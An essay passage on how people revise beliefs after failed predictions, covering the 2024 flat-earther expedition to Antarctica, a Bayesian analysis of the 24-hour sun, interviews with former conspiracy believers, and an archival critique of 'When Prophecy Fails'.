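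Will Duffy, the pastor of a small church near Denver, organized an expedition to Antarctica after failing to argue a friend out of believing in a flat Earth. He called it the Final Experiment and invited 24 well-known flat-earthers and 24 well-known round-earthers. According to the expedition's website, both sides agreed that a 24-hour sun would settle the question. *What Happened During Flat-Earthers' "Final Experiment" In Antarctica* (Felton, 2025) reports that Duffy promised to concede that the Earth was flat if the sun set.

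Two of the flat-earthers who went also committed to treating the trip as a test. According to Baptist News Global, a Christian news site, Campanella said before the trip that it would be the final experiment if he was there and clouds didn't cover the sky the whole time. Lisbeth Acosta, a less prominent flat-earther, said that a sun that stayed up for 24 hours was "definitely something that I'm going to have to reconsider", because the flat-earth model didn't account for it.

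Most of the invited flat-earthers stayed away. Duffy says that David Weiss and Eric Dubay, two of the best known, turned down free trips, although both had said that a 24-hour sun would be a problem for their model. Wombatech's *The Final Experiment*, a wiki whose editors are firmly on the round-earth side, lists five flat-earthers who refused and 15 who never answered, including Knodel's channel. Invitees could take part without travelling, by interviewing Duffy on their own channels or publicly suggesting an improvement to the experiment. Three of the 24 flat-earthers took part, compared with 11 of the 24 round-earthers.

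Some of those who refused may have secretly expected to be wrong, and Salow's argument about avoiding evidence applies to anyone who turned down a free look at something they claimed to be sure of. But 13 round-earthers didn't answer either, and they were presumably confident about the sun. Work or family may have kept some people from going, and others may not have wanted to give a stranger's project publicity.

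On 14 December 2024 Duffy flew from Chile to Union Glacier, a private camp at almost 80 degrees south, with four flat-earthers (Campanella, Acosta, Austin Whitsitt and Jonathan Mariande) and four round-earthers. The group set up almost a dozen cameras that evening and broadcast live at midnight. The sun was well above the horizon and didn't set. Duffy told Real Science Radio, a Christian programme, that they also filmed it for 24 hours without a cut.

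All the flat-earthers whose reactions Baptist News Global reports accepted what they saw, but they drew different conclusions:

- Campanella said "sometimes you are wrong in life". He now believed in the 24-hour sun and thought the usual flat map no longer worked, but that day he still left open whether another flat map might.
- Acosta accepted the sun too, but said it didn't prove that the Earth was a globe.
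- Whitsitt said flat-earthers had been wrong about the sun and should admit it. He thought this neither falsified a flat Earth nor proved a globe, and called it "a singular data point".

Campanella went further within weeks. ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Takes Flat-Earthers to Antarctica* quotes him as saying "the flat Earth doesn't work for me", though he still didn't feel as if he was on a sphere. Whitsitt remained unconvinced. There are no widely reported statements from either man in 2026, and most accounts of the aftermath come from round-earthers. Wombatech describes a "mass exodus" from the movement but gives no figure for its original size.

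### Explaining away the witnesses

Duffy had tried to answer accusations of fakery in advance. When critics said he would play a recording, he brought equipment to broadcast live and answered viewers' comments on air. When someone claimed that the authorities had tampered with Antarctic time zones, the group took the time from Ushuaia in Argentina. They also recorded the positions of sunspots so that people elsewhere could check that everyone was seeing the same sun.

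Many flat-earthers still called it a hoax. Some said the participants were in a studio, and others said Duffy had filmed at the North Pole in June. Dean Odle, an Alabama pastor who had refused an invitation, suggested in a sermon that Satan might have posed as the light in the sky. Well-known flat-earthers accused Whitsitt of lying, even though he still defended the possibility of a flat Earth.

Some of these excuses have consequences that people can check. The sun moves from left to right in the far north and from right to left in the far south. The sunspots in the film should also match those that astronomers photographed that December, and those in footage from June wouldn't. The excuse that invokes Satan can't be checked this way, because he could match any sunspots.

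People who only watched the broadcast had to rely on testimony, but it was unusually good. Flat-earthers had trusted Campanella and Whitsitt for years, and neither had an obvious reason to help the other side. Whitsitt told viewers the group had followed their compasses south for four hours. Before the trip, Duffy's critics had said no real flat-earther would go. When two famous ones agreed, the critics called all famous flat-earthers plants, so Duffy also took Acosta, whom few people had heard of.

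Anyone who would have believed Campanella if he had reported a sunset can't consistently give no weight to his report that the sun stayed up. His report could be worthless only to someone who expected him to say the same thing whether or not the sun set. Few of his followers seem to have expected this before he went.

### When redrawing the map stops being reasonable

The four flat-earthers in Antarctica had seen the sun themselves, so they could no longer say that the film was fake. But as in the earlier cases, they could still blame an auxiliary assumption, their map, because they had needed both a flat Earth and a particular map of it to predict a sunset.

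Whitsitt is right that one observation needn't overturn a belief. How far it should shift the belief depends on how confident he was in the prediction. Suppose a flat-earther is 95% sure that the Earth is flat, which is odds of 19 to 1, and thinks a flat Earth has only a 5% chance of a 24-hour sun in Antarctica. If the Earth is a globe, the 24-hour sun is certain. When he sees it, his odds should fall to 0.95 to 1, so he should now think a globe slightly more likely.

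To stay 90% sure that the Earth is flat, Whitsitt would have to have believed beforehand that a flat Earth had about a 47% chance of having a 24-hour sun. Someone who believed that would have said before the trip that it might prove nothing, but Whitsitt said that he "definitely didn't think" there was a 24-hour sun. Confident predictions are more informative when they succeed, but they should also lower our confidence more when they fail.

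After that loss, it is fair to look for a better map, as Le Verrier looked for Vulcan. Whitsitt said he had seen a physical demonstration that might reconcile a flat Earth with the sun's behavior, and that data from the trip would help to test it. That is a sensible response for a week or a month, but the new map has to explain more than what the sun did at one camp.

On the old map, the sun in mid-December stays about 12,600 km from the North Pole, and Union Glacier is about 18,900 km from it. At noon the sun would be 6,300 km from the camp. At midnight it would be on the far side of the pole, 31,500 km away, and its light would have to cross the North Pole, the eastern United States and Ecuador, all in darkness, to light up Antarctica. If the sun were about 5,000 km up, as many flat-earthers say, it would also look four times as wide at noon as at midnight, but it looks the same size all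 day.

In a video linked from the Metabunk thread, Jos Leys works out the path the sun would have to take over a flat map to fit the observations from Union Glacier. One contributor calls the result a silly orbit and says the same data make much more sense on a sphere. According to Wombatech, other flat-earthers now propose an Earth on which travellers who reach one edge reappear at the other, as in the video game Pac-Man. While at the camp, Campanella pointed out another difficulty, that the moon seemed to circle it too.

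The flat-earthers could have found such problems without going to Antarctica. Duffy says that the sun puzzled them during their days in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile. On their map, the December sun should never be more than about 52 degrees from due north there, so it should rise in the north-east. It actually rises in the south-east, as it does in December in Sydney, Buenos Aires and Cape Town, where millions of people could check this for themselves.

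A determined flat-earther could make almost all of these observations fit a disc by changing the laws of physics so that light bends and rulers stretch by whatever amount he needs. But to know how much light should bend in a given place, he would have to work out what we would see there on a globe. He would then be taking his predictions from the globe, and his only reason to prefer the disc would be that it is flat.

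Long before that, he should notice that each repair came after the failure and that none has predicted anything new. If his next map correctly predicted something that surprised astronomers, as Le Verrier and Adams did with Neptune's position, even round-earthers should take notice. If it only accounts for the midnight sun, his confidence shouldn't recover. Campanella seems to have reached about the right conclusion. He said he had tried to make the map work and struggled, and then he gave up the belief.

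### What people who left say moved them

Campanella left after a trip to Antarctica, but most people who abandon such beliefs do so without one. Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025) interviewed four former members of online conspiracy communities in autumn 2020 for *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*. Between them, they had believed that the Earth is flat, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, and that cures for cancer were being hidden, among other things. They had typically started watching the videos when they were lonely or after something had gone wrong, such as several deaths in the family.

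All four said that they had never entirely believed everything. One left after other members asked for help in the person's own professional field. Unlike Flat Earth, this was a subject the person really understood, and endorsing the claims seemed unethical. Another had a long conversation with a YouTuber who asked people for their single most convincing piece of evidence about 11 September and then answered it. This person kept slowly discarding arguments until the belief became impossible to hold.

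These accounts fit some of what the experiments found. The professional had gained the competence to judge the arguments, which Ballantyne says amateurs lack. The YouTuber, much like the chatbots, answered the reason a person actually gave. Another former member complained that people who debunked flat Earth on YouTube just laughed at believers, and one who had seen a TV-style debate about 11 September said it never addressed the most convincing points.

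Leaving was also hard. One person had 128 missed calls from the group, along with abuse, and another said members had phoned people's employers. Members who asked the wrong question risked expulsion from a group that might contain most of their friends. So someone can stop believing long before saying so, and continued membership doesn't prove belief.

Matthias and colleagues suggest that every member probably has a little doubt, which others need only reveal. Interviews with four people who left can't show this, because people with doubts are the most likely to leave, and those who left may remember more doubt than they had. Five of the nine people the researchers identified as suitable declined or dropped out. The researchers also recommend less emphasis on factual rebuttal, partly because they fear the backfire effect. That seems too cautious, since the effect has turned out to be rare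 and a factual rebuttal helped one of the four interviewees.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

The idea that failed predictions strengthen belief comes largely from one book. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials were guiding her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, with several paid observers, to see what would happen when the flood didn't come.

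*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the group had shown little interest in recruiting before December. On the night a flying saucer was due to collect them, the believers waited for hours, but it never came. Early in the morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers then telephoned newspapers to share the news. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed people who have support from other believers respond to such a failure by looking for converts.

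Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. Charles Laughead, a doctor, had lost his job over the prophecy and couldn't undo that. It would be easier for him to believe the sacrifice had been worthwhile, and new converts would make this easier still. The psychologists thought the same process might help explain the rise of Christianity.

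### What the archive contains

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened papers in Festinger's archive to argue that this account is largely false. Its author, Thomas Kelly, is an independent scholar in Washington, not the philosopher of the same name who wrote about belief polarization.

Kelly shows that the group was already recruiting before the prophecy failed. Laughead announced the flood in a letter to a saucer magazine, which printed it and a sequel. Martin had been receiving messages since April that told her to spread the news. In one set of notes, Festinger and Schachter themselves describe a vigorous attempt to "sell" the prophecy to five visiting boys.

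The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots. Festinger and his colleagues treat this as a sign of how little recruiting the believers did. On 18 December Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists present this as a good example of recruiting. They expected recruitment to rise after disappointments, and this seems to have shaped how they interpreted the two visits.

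The group did change how it treated journalists after the prediction failed. But Kelly points out that the newspapers had been mocking the believers, who were also busy preparing to leave the planet by memorising a password and removing all the metal from their clothes. When they didn't leave, they had both the time and a reason to give their side of the story.

The researchers took part in the events they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry, and Riecken wrote that he thought he could have taken over the movement. When the saucers didn't come, he called Martin's first explanation "pretty dense" and left the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his supposed doubts. Laughead replied that he had cut all his ties and couldn't let himself doubt, a speech that became evidence for the theory. Riecken went back inside and announced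 that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

The observers also gave the believers false evidence. One, Elizabeth Williams, told the group that she had dreamed of a luminous man who saved her from a flood. The strangers who kept arriving impressed Martin, who took them as independent confirmation, but they were all there because of Festinger's research project. According to the book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, the group's other centre, were heavily committed. Kelly names eight researchers and paid observers involved with the group, so it's hard to know what the believers would have done without them.

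Afterwards the group broke up. Early in 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, but she never defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled. Kelly concludes that she recanted and that every major claim in *When Prophecy Fails* is false.

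There is strong evidence that the researchers interfered and misreported the recruiting, and Kelly has put redacted copies of the documents online for others to check. The evidence that Martin recanted is weaker. Saying she never really expected a physical rescue isn't admitting she was wrong, and she may just have been saving face. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", an attempt to salvage the prophecy. Kelly found no record that he or his wife formally recanted, and all three went on believing in messages from space.

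Kelly answers that this wider belief doesn't count. Festinger and his colleagues compared Martin's group with the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and didn't think the Millerites' disappointment should have made them give up Christianity. By the same standard, Martin only had to give up her belief in the flood. This is a fair criticism of the book, but Martin still abandoned a dated prediction while keeping her belief in its source, much as Whitsitt gave up the idea of an Antarctic sunset but still thought the Earth might be flat.

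Other researchers who looked for the effect have mostly found the reverse. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen and reported in 1962 that the failure didn't lead to recruiting. In 1983 Robert Balch and colleagues found that a failed prophecy left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have lasted through several failed predictions, found that they won fewer converts after a failure.

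Some religious groups survive failed prophecies, and scholars have often concluded that this is normal. Kelly argues that survivorship bias misled these scholars, because a group that collapses within a month leaves few members to interview. In an influential 1985 review, the religion scholar J. Gordon Melton gave five examples of groups that survived. According to Kelly, two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.
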